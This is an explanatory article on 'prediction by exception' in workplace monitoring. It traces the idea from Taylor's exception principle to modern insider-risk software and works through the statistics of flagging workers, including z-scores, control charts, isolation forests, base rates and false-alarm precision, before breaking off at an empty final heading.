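# Prediction by exception in workplace monitoring

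## What prediction by exception is and where the idea comes from

Prediction by exception is a way of dividing work between software and people in which the software handles routine cases and notifies a person only about unusual ones. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb used the phrase in *Prediction Machines* (2018), a book on the business uses of artificial intelligence. Phoebe Moore, who writes on technology at work, applied it a year later to data about staff. In workplace monitoring, the software checks the records that people leave as they work and alerts a supervisor, a fraud analyst or a human resources (HR) officer only when something in a worker's records looks unusual. "Prediction" here means any use of known data to fill in something unknown, including facts about past events, such as whether last week's refund was honest.

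In a hypothetical example, a cashier works for a chain of clothing shops. Each time she gives a customer a refund, the till records her login, the time, the item and the amount. Software compares her refunds with a baseline, the pattern it treats as normal. Here the baseline is the average for all cashiers over the past twelve weeks, which is two refunds per hundred transactions. The company has set a threshold of six per hundred, and nobody looks at a cashier's refunds when the figure is below that. One week her figure is nine, so the system sends a flag, a notice with her name and the figure on it, to a reviewer, the person who checks the flag. The reviewer in this case is an analyst at head office whose job is to find theft.

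The outcome now depends on how much the analyst can see and how much time he has. If he opens the shop's rota, he learns that the cashier spent that week at the returns desk, where refunds are most of the work, and he closes the case as a false alarm. If his screen shows only the figure, and thirty more flags are waiting, he may forward it to the shop manager with a note that the pattern needs explaining. The cashier then has to attend a meeting, perhaps with an HR officer present, to explain refunds that she was right to give.

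Systems of this kind are a form of AI-based worker management. EU-OSHA's *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, from the European Union's workplace safety agency, defines this as a system that gathers data, often in real time, on workers, their workspace, their tasks and their tools. The data go into a model that either makes decisions, wholly or partly on its own, or supplies information to the people who make them. The refund system only supplies information and does not discipline cashiers itself, but it determines which cashiers head office checks. Head office does not check the others, although the till records them just as closely.

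### Taylor's exception principle

The procedure is older than computers. *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911), first presented to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1903, describes the manager of a large business who is overwhelmed by paperwork. He initials every letter and report because he believes that this keeps him in touch with the firm. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an engineer who founded the school of factory organisation known as scientific management, proposed the "exception principle" as a remedy. The manager should receive only short summaries that compare current results with earlier ones. An assistant should first go through these and mark departures from past averages or from the standards, "both the especially good and especially bad exceptions". Taylor expected the manager to learn how the business was doing from a few minutes with the marked summary, which would leave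 the rest of his day for policy and for studying the character and fitness of the important men under him.

The assistant in this scheme does the job that software does in the clothing chain. Taylor had him compare the figures with both past averages and standards. A past average describes what a shop has usually done, while a standard is what management has decided it ought to do. In Taylor's system, standards came from timing each element of a job with a stopwatch. The clothing chain uses an average. If the company instead ruled that no cashier should exceed three refunds in a hundred, the software would be enforcing a standard, and a flag would mean that a cashier had exceeded that limit, regardless of what her colleagues were doing.

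Later managers and accountants called the practice management by exception. They kept Taylor's procedure but narrowed its purpose. Managers set a budget or target, compare it with the result, ignore small differences and refer large ones to someone more senior. They focus mostly on results much worse than planned. Taylor also wanted to know about unusually good results, since a department that suddenly does well is worth a visit, but those results aren't useful in a system that a company has bought to find theft.

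Taylor's passage on the principle is about reports on a business, but elsewhere in the same book he came close to the modern way of monitoring individual workers. He wanted the planning office to record each man's punctuality, unexcused absences, broken rules, spoiled work, damaged tools, skills and earnings, for use in hiring and by an official he called the shop disciplinarian. He also favoured a fixed daily task with a bonus over ordinary piecework, partly because a pieceworker could slow down a good deal before anyone noticed. Under the task system, a man lost his bonus and came to management's attention the first time he fell short, so the task acted as a threshold for flagging a single worker, though Taylor did not describe it in those terms.

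Recording was harder in Taylor's day. Workers had to write their own times on printed cards, and Taylor advised employers to hold back a man's pay until he had filled in his card correctly. A till or handheld scanner creates the record as the worker uses it, so the employer no longer needs the worker's cooperation to get it.

Engineers who automated industrial plants divided work in a similar way. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the "classic" approach as leaving the human operator responsible for abnormal conditions while the automatic system ran the process. She argued that automation may enlarge the problems with the operator that it was supposed to remove. Taylor's exceptions went up to a manager, who gained time from them, whereas Bainbridge's operator is an employee who has to step in.

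### Machines that call for help

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reached the idea through the economics of prediction. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheap, which lowers the value of human prediction because machines can replace it. It also raises the value of human judgement, because somebody still has to decide what each possible outcome is worth. They then ask which predictions people should continue to make.

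The chapter on prediction by exception, *The New Division of Labor*, begins with Chisel, a start-up that Ron Glozman launched in 2015. Law firms must black out the confidential parts of documents before disclosing them. Lawyers and their staff had always done this by hand, reading each document and inking over the passages. Chisel's first product predicted which information in a legal document was confidential.

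Redaction software can black out a line that the firm has a duty to disclose, or leave a client's secret visible. Either mistake is serious enough that a firm would hesitate to let the software work alone, but if a lawyer rereads every page, the software saves very little work. Under prediction by exception, the software would redact the kinds of passage it has processed thousands of times, such as bank account numbers, and pass to a lawyer any clause unlike those in its training data, where its predictions are weakest.

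Bylin (2022), in *Book: Prediction Machines*, a reader's summary of the whole work, sets out the reasoning behind this division. The economists sort prediction problems into four groups:

- Where data are plentiful, machines predict well.
- Where data are known to be scarce, machines do poorly, and people are sometimes good at predicting from very little.
- Where nothing of the kind has happened before, both do badly.
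- Sometimes a machine gives a wrong answer with great confidence, because the model does not capture how the data came about.

The book's example of confident error is hotel pricing. Prices are high and rooms are full in the same season, so a naive model concludes that raising the price will sell more rooms. Prediction by exception is a remedy for scarce data, but it does little about confident error, because a system that calls a person only when its confidence is low won't call one when it is confidently wrong. Similarly, the cashier's assignment to the returns desk caused her refunds, but the till data doesn't include that assignment, and the software can't detect the omission.

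The book supports its claim that people and machines do better together with a 2016 contest in detecting breast cancer. The winning algorithm was right in 92.5 per cent of cases and human pathologists in 96.6 per cent, while their combined predictions were right in 99.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the two make different mistakes, but weaker evidence for prediction by exception, because the 99.5 per cent figure comes from combining human and machine predictions, whereas firms adopt prediction by exception so that people look at only a few cases.

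A second experiment in the book is closer to the workplace. Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomised trial in a bank where a committee reviewed loan applications. Some reviewers saw a machine's score before making their own assessment and others saw it afterwards. Decisions improved in both groups, but more when the score came first, because junior managers could then decide more accurately and needed less help from their superiors. When the score came afterwards, senior managers could compare it with a junior's own assessment, which, Bylin reports, gave juniors a reason to work harder. The prediction was about the applicant in both cases, but in the second the score also became a way to check the employee.

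### Two kinds of exception

*Prediction Machines*, a set of course notes on the book of the same name, forecasts that prediction will become "machine by default and human by exception". "Exception" can mean two things in that phrase, and the lawyer and cashier examples illustrate different meanings.

In the redaction case, the exception is a prediction too uncertain to act on, so the system passes the case to a lawyer, who may do better (there is a mathematical literature on when a model should defer in this way). Nobody's conduct is in question. In the cashier's case, the exception concerns her conduct. The software correctly counted nine refunds in a hundred, and her case stood out because nine is far from two. The analyst has to find out whether she has done something wrong.

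The two meanings of "exception", a rare event and a low-confidence prediction, are easy to confuse because they coincide in many tasks. In Bylin's summary, the machine calls for assistance when an event is rare and its confidence is low, as if these were a single condition. With legal clauses they nearly are, since the software has little data on rare clauses and so makes weak predictions about them. In workplace monitoring, however, a system can measure rare behaviour exactly and identify it as rare with high confidence, though rarity alone does not make the behaviour misconduct.

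The person's work differs too. *Rethinking hybrid human-AI systems*, an essay on how start-ups combine software with human labour, describes the usual pattern for exceptions of uncertainty. An automatic system makes a first attempt, a person takes over where it fails, and the person's answer goes back into the system as training data. Most builders regard the human as a stopgap whom they will need less as the model improves. That makes sense where a question has a right answer that the lawyer can find on the page. The analyst has to ask why a cashier gave so many refunds, and the answer is outside the data, though the cashier often knows it. More accurate counting would not remove the question, because some cashier will always have the highest figure.

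One flag can also combine the two. When a fraud model puts the chance of theft at fifty per cent, the analyst who receives the flag is both helping to resolve an uncertain prediction and investigating a colleague.

*OSH and the Future of Work* (Moore, 2019), a discussion paper for EU-OSHA on occupational safety and health, introduces the term while describing people analytics. People analytics is the use of data about staff to make decisions on hiring, appraisal and promotion, and to estimate who is likely to leave. Moore writes that people often do not understand how the algorithms behind these tools work, yet organisations give programs the authority to make predictions by exception. In a footnote, Moore defines the term as computers processing large data sets and making reliable predictions from routine data, while also picking out outliers and notifying people that they should check something,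 assist or intervene.

The word "assistance" in Moore's definition fits the economists' sense of the term, but "outliers" and "checks" also allow the other sense. The surrounding text favours that other sense, because Moore is discussing data about people. The paper's list includes keyboard clicks, the number and content of telephone calls, websites visited, movements around the office, satellite-tracked locations outside work, the content of emails, and tone of voice. An outlier in data like these is somebody who typed less than usual, was somewhere unexpected, or sounded different on the telephone. Moore repeats the definition almost word for word in a later chapter, BBVA OpenMind's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, again in a passage on people analytics.

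This is a fair extension of the phrase, since a system that flags unusual refunds handles the routine cases and refers the rest to a person. But the economists would call in a person because people can be better than machines at predicting from few data. That gives an employer no reason to think that an unusual number of refunds is suspicious, or that an analyst who has never met the cashier will interpret her week more accurately than the software did. The case for flagging conduct has to rest on Taylor's argument that managers have too little attention to examine everyone, together with some evidence that the unusual cases contain more wrongdoing than the ordinary ones. Such evidence may well exist for refunds, but it is harder to imagine for tone of voice.

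These sources do not show how common either kind is. Moore reported in 2019 that about 40 per cent of HR functions in international companies were using AI applications, but that figure does not separate out systems that flag individual workers.

### The people in the chain

The people in the refund example each know different things about it. The cashier knows why she gave the refunds but may not know that a threshold exists. The analyst knows that she crossed it and perhaps little else. The managers who configured the system chose the twelve-week average and the figure of six in a hundred. The economists would call that choice judgement, because the managers had to weigh the harm of missing a thief against the harm of troubling an honest cashier. Bylin notes that once people have made such a judgement, they can build it into software as a threshold. In that sense, people did decide to look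 into the cashier's refunds, but they decided months earlier and without her in mind.

The software vendor decides what the system can measure and how much of its workings the customer may inspect. These design choices can affect many workplaces at once. Moore mentions HireVue, whose product for judging filmed job interviews was in use at more than 600 companies by 2019. That product is for recruitment, but monitoring products can spread in the same way. According to Moore, works councils, which are elected to represent staff in many European firms, are often unaware of what such tools can do, and some employers install them without consulting the council.

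Workplaces differ most in the reviewer's position. Taylor's manager sat at the top of the firm, and the exceptions were reported for his use. *Management by Exception* (Pelosin, 2016), a short essay by a practitioner, describes a company whose business is written into software that runs routine operations and involves people only where necessary. For example, when an order arrives, the software checks the stock, then prompts warehouse staff to pick the goods and a quality inspector to approve the shipment. It then identifies what needs replacing and prompts someone to approve the purchase. Pelosin values the arrangement for its standardisation and efficiency.

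Picking goods from a shelf is routine in a warehouse. It counts as an intervention only because the software cannot do it, and the picker spends the whole working day on these requests. Moore has claimed elsewhere that prediction by exception reverses the power relationship between people and machines, and a job like this one is an obvious place to test that claim. The picker also confirms each pick to the system. If the employer keeps the times of those confirmations, it can use them as the baseline for flags about the picker.

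## How software decides what counts as an exception

Suppose the warehouse's managers keep the times of those confirmations. They can see how many items each picker collects in an hour, and they want a list of people for a supervisor to look into. Software can draw up that list with anything from a one-line rule to a neural network, and one method may flag a picker whom another does not.

### Rules and averages

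The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as "flag anyone who picks fewer than 80 items an hour". Workers can understand the rule and check whether the software applied it correctly, which is much harder with more complex methods. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee the circumstances. A limit of 80 that suits paperbacks makes no sense for televisions, and it stays at 80 when the stock changes.

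Many systems therefore calculate the limit from data. The usual tool is the z-score:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is one worker's figure, and the standard deviation measures how widely everyone's figures spread around the mean. If the figures follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them lie within two standard deviations of the mean. If pickers average 100 items an hour with a standard deviation of 12, and the company sets its flag at two standard deviations below the mean, the threshold is 76. A picker who manages 74 has a z-score of −2.17, so the system flags him.

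But this picker handles heavy goods. Workers on heavy goods average 78 items an hour with a standard deviation of 9, so his z-score among them is (74 − 78) / 9, or −0.44. He is slightly slower than the group's average and far from being flagged. Both calculations are correct, but the result depends on which group the company compares him with.

Suppose forty of the warehouse's 1,000 pickers handle heavy goods, and speeds in each group follow a bell curve. In a typical week, about 16 of the forty would fall below 76, compared with about 13 of the other 960. The heavy-goods group would receive more than half of the flags despite making up only 4 per cent of the staff. A separate baseline fixes this, but it lowers the threshold for heavy goods to 60, so a picker in that group who drops from 85 to 65 goes unnoticed. The company also cannot keep dividing its staff into smaller and smaller groups,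 because an average of three or four people is unreliable.

Outliers also distort the mean and standard deviation that are supposed to expose them. Take a team of eight in which six people pick 96, 98, 100, 102, 104 and 106 items an hour, while two have faulty scanners that record 40 and 45. The bad readings pull the mean down to 86 and push the standard deviation up to 27. Even the reading of 40 then has a z-score of only −1.7, and the system flags nobody. A robust version replaces the mean with the median, the middle value, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that middle value:

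robust z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The constant puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. In this team the median is 99 and the MAD is 4, so the reading of 40 scores about −9.9 and the system flags both pickers, although their scanners are at fault. The formula fails when more than half the readings are identical, because the MAD is then zero. This often happens with counts of rare acts, such as copying files to a memory stick.

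### A worker's own record

Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality at the Bell telephone companies, devised the control chart in the 1920s to separate the ordinary variation in manufactured parts from variation with a specific cause. An employer can draw the same chart for a worker, with her average as the centre line and limits that are usually three standard deviations either side of it. If she averages 100 items an hour, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 8, the lower limit is 76.

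A chart like this catches a sudden collapse and misses a slow decline. If she settles at 90 items an hour, most of her days stay well inside the limits. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart deals with this by carrying each day's shortfall forward:

S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + 100 − x − 4)

The 4 allows for normal fluctuation. If she works at 90 items an hour, S grows by 6 a day, so a system with an alarm level of 40 flags her on the seventh day.

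Comparing workers with themselves would avoid singling out the heavy-goods picker, whose own average already reflects the weight of what he lifts. But the result depends on the period the company uses as a reference. A worker who rushed through her probation to secure the job may not be able to keep up the baseline she set, while one who started slowly has plenty of room to slow down. In a factory, an engineer who sees a point outside the limits looks for a cause, which might be the material or the machine, but when the chart has a worker's name on it, it is easy to assume that she is the cause.

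### Ranking against peers

Some employers rank workers instead of setting a threshold. A rule that flags the slowest 5 per cent will flag 50 of 1,000 workers every week, even if they all start picking a fifth faster or the company is happy with everyone's pace. This appeals to companies because supervisors know how many cases they will get, but it means that whether a worker is flagged depends partly on what her colleagues did that week.

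Luck also affects who gets flagged. If the 1,000 workers were equally good and chance alone decided their ranking each week, 93 per cent would be flagged at least once within a year.

A z-score threshold can work as a ranking even if no one intends it to. On a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If a company with 1,000 pickers uses that threshold and recalculates the mean and standard deviation every week, it will flag about 23 of them each week, however fast they become. The number of flags can fall to zero only if the company keeps the threshold fixed.

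### Learned anomaly detection

The methods described so far use one measurement at a time. A picker's record may contain dozens, including speed, errors, start times, breaks and routes through the building, and their combination can be unusual even when each one is normal. Machine learning methods can score the whole record.

One of the best known is the isolation forest, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008. Most detectors first build a profile of normal data, as *Anomaly Detection in Beehives* (2021) explains, whereas an isolation forest measures how easily it can separate one record from the others. *RIFT* (2026), which compares records by the same principle, sets out the procedure:

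1. Take a random sample of the records.
2. Choose one measurement at random, then a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample, and split the records at that value.
3. Split each part again in the same way, until every record is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.
4. Count the splits it took to isolate each record, then repeat with many trees and average the counts.

An odd record ends up alone after a few splits, while one in the middle of the crowd takes many. The average count, written E(h(x)), means little by itself because larger samples need more splits. The method therefore divides it by the number of splits expected in a sample of n records. *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (2022) gives that number as

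c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

where H(n − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/(n − 1). The anomaly score is then

s = 2^(−E(h(x)) / c(n))

With a sample of 256 records, c(n) is about 10.2. A picker whose record takes 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, and one whose record takes only 4 scores 0.76. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly, while scores around 0.5 or lower indicate normal data. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off. *Improved Anomaly Detection by Using the Attention-Based Isolation Forest* (2022) expresses it as a threshold τ between 0 and 1. In scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, the user can instead enter the expected proportion of anomalies, and the software sets the cut-off to match. Like the fixed 5 per cent, this decides in advance what share of records to flag, though few managers would recognise the similarity.

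The formula works the same for beehive sensors, insurance claims and warehouse staff because it contains nothing about what the measurements mean. A picker who starts at four in the morning and visits only three aisles is easy to isolate, even if she does so to restock the pharmacy cage, and so is the fastest worker in the building. Taylor wanted to hear about especially good results, but a supervisor who receives only a score of 0.76 can't tell whether it reflects good work, bad work or an early start.

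Another common approach scores each record by its reconstruction error. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses the record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Training on past records makes it good at rebuilding common patterns. The score is usually the sum of the squared differences between the original measurements and the rebuilt ones. If nearly everyone in the training data worked full time, long hours went with high weekly totals, so the network may rebuild a part-timer's week badly and give it a high score even though nothing is wrong with it. Widespread misconduct causes the opposite error. If half the warehouse routinely skips a safety check, the training data contains many examples of it, so the network rebuilds the pattern well and gives it a low score.

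### Scores trained on past cases

These methods can be used without information about who did anything wrong, but a supervised risk score requires it. The company labels old records according to whether each one led to, say, a proven theft or a formal warning, then trains a model to find which measurements are associated with the label. The model then estimates the probability of that outcome for each new record. The advantage is that the score relates to an outcome the company cares about, rather than only to how rare a record is.

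The label, however, records what the company found out and chose to act on. Imagine 500 workers on the day shift and 500 on the night shift, with 20 thieves in each. Security guards spend most of their time on the night shift and catch 16 thieves there, but only 5 on the day shift. In the training data, 3.2 per cent of night workers and 1 per cent of day workers are labelled thieves, so the model rates night workers as more than three times as likely to steal. If the company then sends its guards wherever scores are high, they will catch even more thieves at night, and the next round of training will seem to confirm the pattern.

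Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. Developers usually hold back some of the old cases and check the model's predictions against them, but the guards labeled those cases too, so a model that copies the guards' habits does well on the test. Discipline for lateness or rudeness is an even less reliable label than theft, since it depends on which managers write people up. To find out how much misconduct the old checks missed, the company would have to investigate a random sample of workers, including those with low scores.

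### Software that reads messages

Emails, chats and calls need different treatment because their meaning matters. The oldest technique is to search them for words on a list. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024), a study for the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs, found that the security company Forcepoint supplied a list for detecting "negative sentiment", which employers could edit and which included "anger", "disappointed" and "mockery". Software of this kind flags any message that contains a listed word, regardless of who feels the emotion or why.

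Classifiers learn from sample texts. In 2024, Microsoft offered 59 ready-made classifiers for content ranging from profanity and threats to money laundering. It also let employers train their own with as few as 50 samples, though Christl doubts that such small training sets can give reliable results. Some of the ready-made classifiers worked only in English, so the quality of monitoring could depend on which language colleagues used.

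Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the latest method. Microsoft documentation from 2026 refers to content safety classifiers that use them. In a typical design, the software gives the model a written policy and a message or call transcript, and has it choose which category the text belongs to. It may also have the model give a severity rating and a short reason. The software sends a reviewer only the text rated above a chosen severity.

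A language model can cope with misspellings, slang and hints that contain no suspicious word, so it suits the task much better than a word list. It can also misread a joke between friends or mistake a quotation for a statement, for example by flagging a worker who forwards a threat to HR to report it. Errors in a call transcript carry over into the result, and rewording the policy can change the answer for the same message. If the model also gives a confidence figure, the employer needs to test it against cases that people have checked, because it may not match how often the model is right.

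Being able to invent new categories more easily may matter as much as accuracy. In 2022 Microsoft announced a classifier for messages in which employees said they intended to leave, then withdrew the plan after a public outcry. Christl points out that employers could still train something similar themselves. With a language model they would not need the 50 samples, since a sentence of instructions might be enough. This sort of message counts as an exception because it fits a description somebody wrote. There is no baseline, so it counts however common such messages are.

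### Unusual does not mean wrong

Most of these methods can show only that behaviour is rare, not that it is misconduct. Christl reports that Microsoft's manual for Sentinel, its security monitoring system, describes anomalies as "notoriously very noisy" and says that a single one is not a strong sign of malicious behaviour. Misconduct can also be so common that honest behaviour is the outlier, as when most drivers falsify their rest breaks.

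Because of how these methods work, some workers will stand out more than others. A new employee has no history for a control chart, works more slowly and opens many files and systems for the first time. One example search in Sentinel's documentation looks for helpdesk staff who have used a resource for the first time when their peers don't usually use it, and this could match much of what a trainee does in the first month. A disabled worker who dictates to her computer produces few keystrokes. A pregnant worker may take more breaks, attend medical appointments and move to lighter duties partway through her baseline period. Anyone whose manager asks them to cover an unusual task, as happened to the cashier at the returns desk, will also have unusual data.

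Part-time workers also face a purely statistical disadvantage, even when the company measures speed per hour, because an average over fewer hours varies more. Suppose two pickers have the same mean speed, and each picker's speed varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 24 items. The standard deviation of the weekly average is 24 divided by the square root of the hours worked, which is 4 for a 36-hour week and 8 for a 9-hour week. If the company flags any weekly average more than 8 items below the mean, it will flag the full-timer by chance in about 2 per cent of weeks and the part-timer in about 16 per cent.

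Statisticians can correct for hours worked quite easily, but pregnancy and disability are harder to correct for. Deleting those fields from the data does not help, because the breaks and missing keystrokes remain. Adjusting the baseline requires the employer to know about the condition, so a worker may have to disclose her health to the monitoring system to avoid being flagged. A supervisor who knows her could take her condition into account, provided the flag reaches that supervisor.

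### Drift

A baseline also goes out of date as the data change, so that a pattern learned from last year's data no longer describes this year's. Engineers call this drift. It can be sudden, as when offices sent their staff home in 2020 and logins from unfamiliar places became normal, or gradual, as when a warehouse shifts to bulkier goods and everyone's speed declines.

One remedy is to update the baseline, and researchers have adapted most methods to do so. *RIFT* mentions two versions of the isolation forest for data that arrive continuously, BWOAIF and IForestASD. But the company has to choose how quickly to drop old data. A baseline that covers the past year will produce false alarms for months after a change in the stock. One that covers only the past two weeks adapts quickly, but an employee who steals a little more each week can gradually shift it until the system treats her thefts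 as normal.

Updating can also recreate the ranking problem over time, by raising the standard without anyone deciding to raise it. In the earlier example, pickers average 100 items an hour and anyone below 76 is flagged. If everyone flagged leaves and the company recalculates, the mean of the remaining pickers is 100.7 and the standard deviation is 11.3, which raises the threshold to 78. Someone who steadily picks 77 items an hour is now flagged, although nobody has changed pace.

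### Insider-risk software

Software that scores employees as possible security threats combines most of these methods in one product. Vendors call it insider-risk management, or user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) when it also looks for outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. Staff do sometimes sell customer data or take trade secrets to a competitor. Christl examined manuals, training videos and marketing material from several vendors, focusing on Forcepoint and Microsoft. These sources are good evidence of what the products can do but weak evidence of what happens to workers. Christl acknowledges that it remains largely unclear how employers configure and use the software.

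Forcepoint's product, as sold up to late 2023, used behavioural models to score single patterns, such as unusual volumes of data leaving the network. It combined these into scenarios, then into an overall score for each person, and listed the "most suspicious" employees of the past 24 hours by name. A chart compared each employee with departmental peers and with their own past behaviour. One scenario, "Negative Workplace Behavior", included models for reduced productivity and for talking to fewer colleagues than before. Those patterns would also fit somebody who had just moved to a quieter job. By August 2024, after Forcepoint's government business changed owners, another company, Everfox, appeared to be selling these systems.

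Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management is easier to follow up to the present because its documentation is public and current. The steps below follow that documentation as of May 2026, applied to an imaginary sales account manager whose employer uses the software to look for data leaks.

Scoring starts only after a triggering event, which may be a resignation date from the HR system or a serious alert from another security tool. Some policies start with a poor performance review or a demotion, on the theory that a disgruntled employee is more likely to do harm. If two colleagues download the same files, such a policy will score only the one who has just received a poor review. The software may still collect the other's activity for an investigator to look at later.

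Once a bad review has triggered the policy, the software compares an employee's actions with fixed daily thresholds. In Microsoft's example, 10 or more events a day on SharePoint, its document-sharing service, have a lower impact on the score, 20 or more a medium one and 30 or more a higher one. If she downloads 24 files on Tuesday, the alert will tend to be of medium severity. The employer can set these thresholds itself or accept the software's recommendations, which are based on the previous 10 days of activity in the organisation. Because that period is short, recommendations based on a quiet fortnight in August could make ordinary end-of-quarter activity look like widespread theft.

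The software can also compare her activity with a norm. One option raises the score if she does more than is usual for her on that day. Another adds up everything she has sent out of the company over 30 days, by any route, and compares the total with the norm for the organisation or for her peers. Microsoft's example is a salesperson, who sends more email to outsiders than the average employee but may be typical of people with similar jobs. Peer groups are a sensible answer to this heavy-goods problem. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies*, in a 2025 version, lists three ways to form them: by access to similar SharePoint sites, by position in the hierarchy and by similar job title. By default, though, the score used the norm for the whole organisation. The comparison is also less accurate if the employer doesn't keep job titles and reporting lines up to date in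 Microsoft's directory.

The software can also look at the order of events. Downloading files, renaming them, emailing them to an outside address and then deleting them may each be innocent, but together they resemble an attempt to take data and hide the evidence. Such sequences are probably better evidence than volume alone, because fewer innocent explanations fit all the steps.

Employers can also have the software analyse what people write. Microsoft offers indicators for "employment stressor events", which include emotional outbursts, bullying and failure to take criticism. It says these events can affect the behaviour of "initiators or targets of bad behavior" in ways that relate to insider risk. By this reasoning, if a colleague bullies the account manager, both of them may be a danger to the company. Newer indicators cover the prompts that employees type into AI tools and the actions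 of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

Microsoft now replaces names with pseudonyms by default, which may protect the employee from a reviewer's prejudices at first but does not change how the software calculates the score. CrowdStrike's *Exposing Insider Threats through Data Protection, Identity, and HR Context* also advertises a mixture of behavioural anomalies and personnel data. Texas A&M's *Insider Risk Management*, a university's guide to the Microsoft tool, lists performance improvement plans among the HR events that employers can feed in. It describes a common scenario in which a user suddenly downloads ten times their normal volume of files.

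A reviewer then has to work out what the score means. Microsoft's material for a related product suggests that the person might be an engineer whose job often involves unusual activity, or a "disgruntled employee who just got passed over for a promotion". If the reviewer closes the account manager's case as a policy violation, and her employer has turned on the relevant option, that decision will raise her later scores. The same 24 downloads will then score higher the next time she makes them, even if the reviewer was wrong.

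## Where the threshold is set, and how many flags are wrong

The reviewer who opens the account manager's case wants to know how likely it is that she is taking data. Besides her score, he would need to know how many people in the company take data, and how often the software gives a score like hers to people who don't.

### Base rates and precision

Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right, depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of workers who have a real problem. The detection rate, d, is the share of those workers whom the software flags, and the false alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent workers whom it flags. Then

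precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If 50 of a company's 10,000 workers are stealing, software that flags 90 per cent of the thieves and 2 per cent of everyone else will produce 45 correct flags and 199 false alarms. Precision is 45 out of 244, or about 18 per cent, so more than four in five of the people flagged have stolen nothing, despite the software's low error rates.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

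| Change | Right flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Software flags every thief | 50 | 199 | 20% |
| False alarm rate falls to 1% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 500 workers are stealing | 450 | 190 | 70% |

A better detection rate barely helps, because there are only five more thieves to find. The base rate makes the biggest difference, and the employer has little control over it. The same software could therefore be useful for detecting common misconduct, such as false timesheets, but nearly useless for detecting rare misconduct.

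The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American scientific review, gives an extreme example in which 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, take a test more accurate than any real polygraph. With a threshold that catches eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. Raising the threshold cuts that number to 39, but then eight of the spies pass. Precision is about 0.5 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second.

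A failed test is much more likely to identify a guilty person when investigators already have suspects. The National Research Council considers a weaker test given to people who, on other evidence, have a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. Of those who fail, 81 per cent are guilty. If an agency gives the same test to a whole workforce in which one person in a thousand is an offender, 0.4 per cent of those who fail are guilty. For the clothing chain, the first case is like investigating which of four people took money from a particular till, and the second is like searching every cashier's refunds for signs of theft.

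### What the published rates mean

A headline accuracy figure can hide how many flags are wrong. The software in the example is right about 9,796 of the 10,000 workers, so a vendor could advertise it as 98 per cent accurate, even though a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.5 per cent accurate. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) rejects accuracy as a measure because every harmless case that the software ignores counts as a success.

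The term "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous. Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found that researchers on network intrusions use it for several quantities. Some divide the false alarms by all the innocent cases, as in the formula above, while others divide them by all the flags. The company's software has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent by the first definition and 82 per cent by the second.

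Test data can also overstate precision. Erbacher mentions a data set in which 40 per cent of the cases are positive. On data like that, software with the company's detection and false alarm rates would have a precision of 97 per cent, and the buyer would discover only after installing it that its precision in use was 18 per cent.

*AnyThreat* (2018), which proposes a way to detect insider threats, lists the false positive rates that developers reported for three earlier systems: 0.18 to 1 per cent, 2.5 per cent and 4.73 per cent. In the example company, with the detection rate still at 90 per cent, the lowest of these would give a precision of just over 70 per cent and the highest about 9 per cent. But the developers measured these false positive rates on data sets not designed for insider threats, so the rates may not hold in a live workplace.

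Erbacher cites a survey by the security company FireEye that is closer to daily practice. More than a third of the responding security executives, all at large companies, said they received over 10,000 alerts a month, and 52 per cent of those alerts were false positives. This is a share of alerts, so it corresponds to a precision of 48 per cent. But the survey covers every kind of security alert and relies on what executives told a vendor, so it is a weak guide to flags about staff.

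The workload also depends on what the software scores. Erbacher calculates that if a tool raises false alarms on 0.37 per cent of network packets, the small units in which data travel, a site with 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. No employer has as many workers to score as that site has packets, but many have a similar problem when they score messages. If 10,000 employees each send 40 messages a day, the same 0.37 per cent produces 1,480 false alarms. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, one analyst would need about 123 hours to review a single day's false alarms.

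### False alarms over a year

The 199 false alarms come from checking everyone once. Many systems check every day, so the risk accumulates. If an honest worker has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each day, her chance of at least one over a year of 220 working days is 1 − 0.98^220, or about 99 per cent, and she can expect four or five. To keep her yearly risk down to 5 per cent, the company would need a daily false alarm rate of about one in 4,300.

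This calculation assumes that each day is independent, which is unlikely because the things that make honest people look unusual, such as a disability or an odd assignment, usually last for more than a day. At the other extreme, a tenth of the staff might have a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm every day while everyone else has none. The average would still be 2 per cent, but that tenth would get about 44 false alarms each.

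Repeated flags on the same person are weaker evidence than they appear, because one innocent cause can produce them all. A reviewer who sees a tenth flag may mistakenly think the case against that person is growing.

### Whose losses set the threshold

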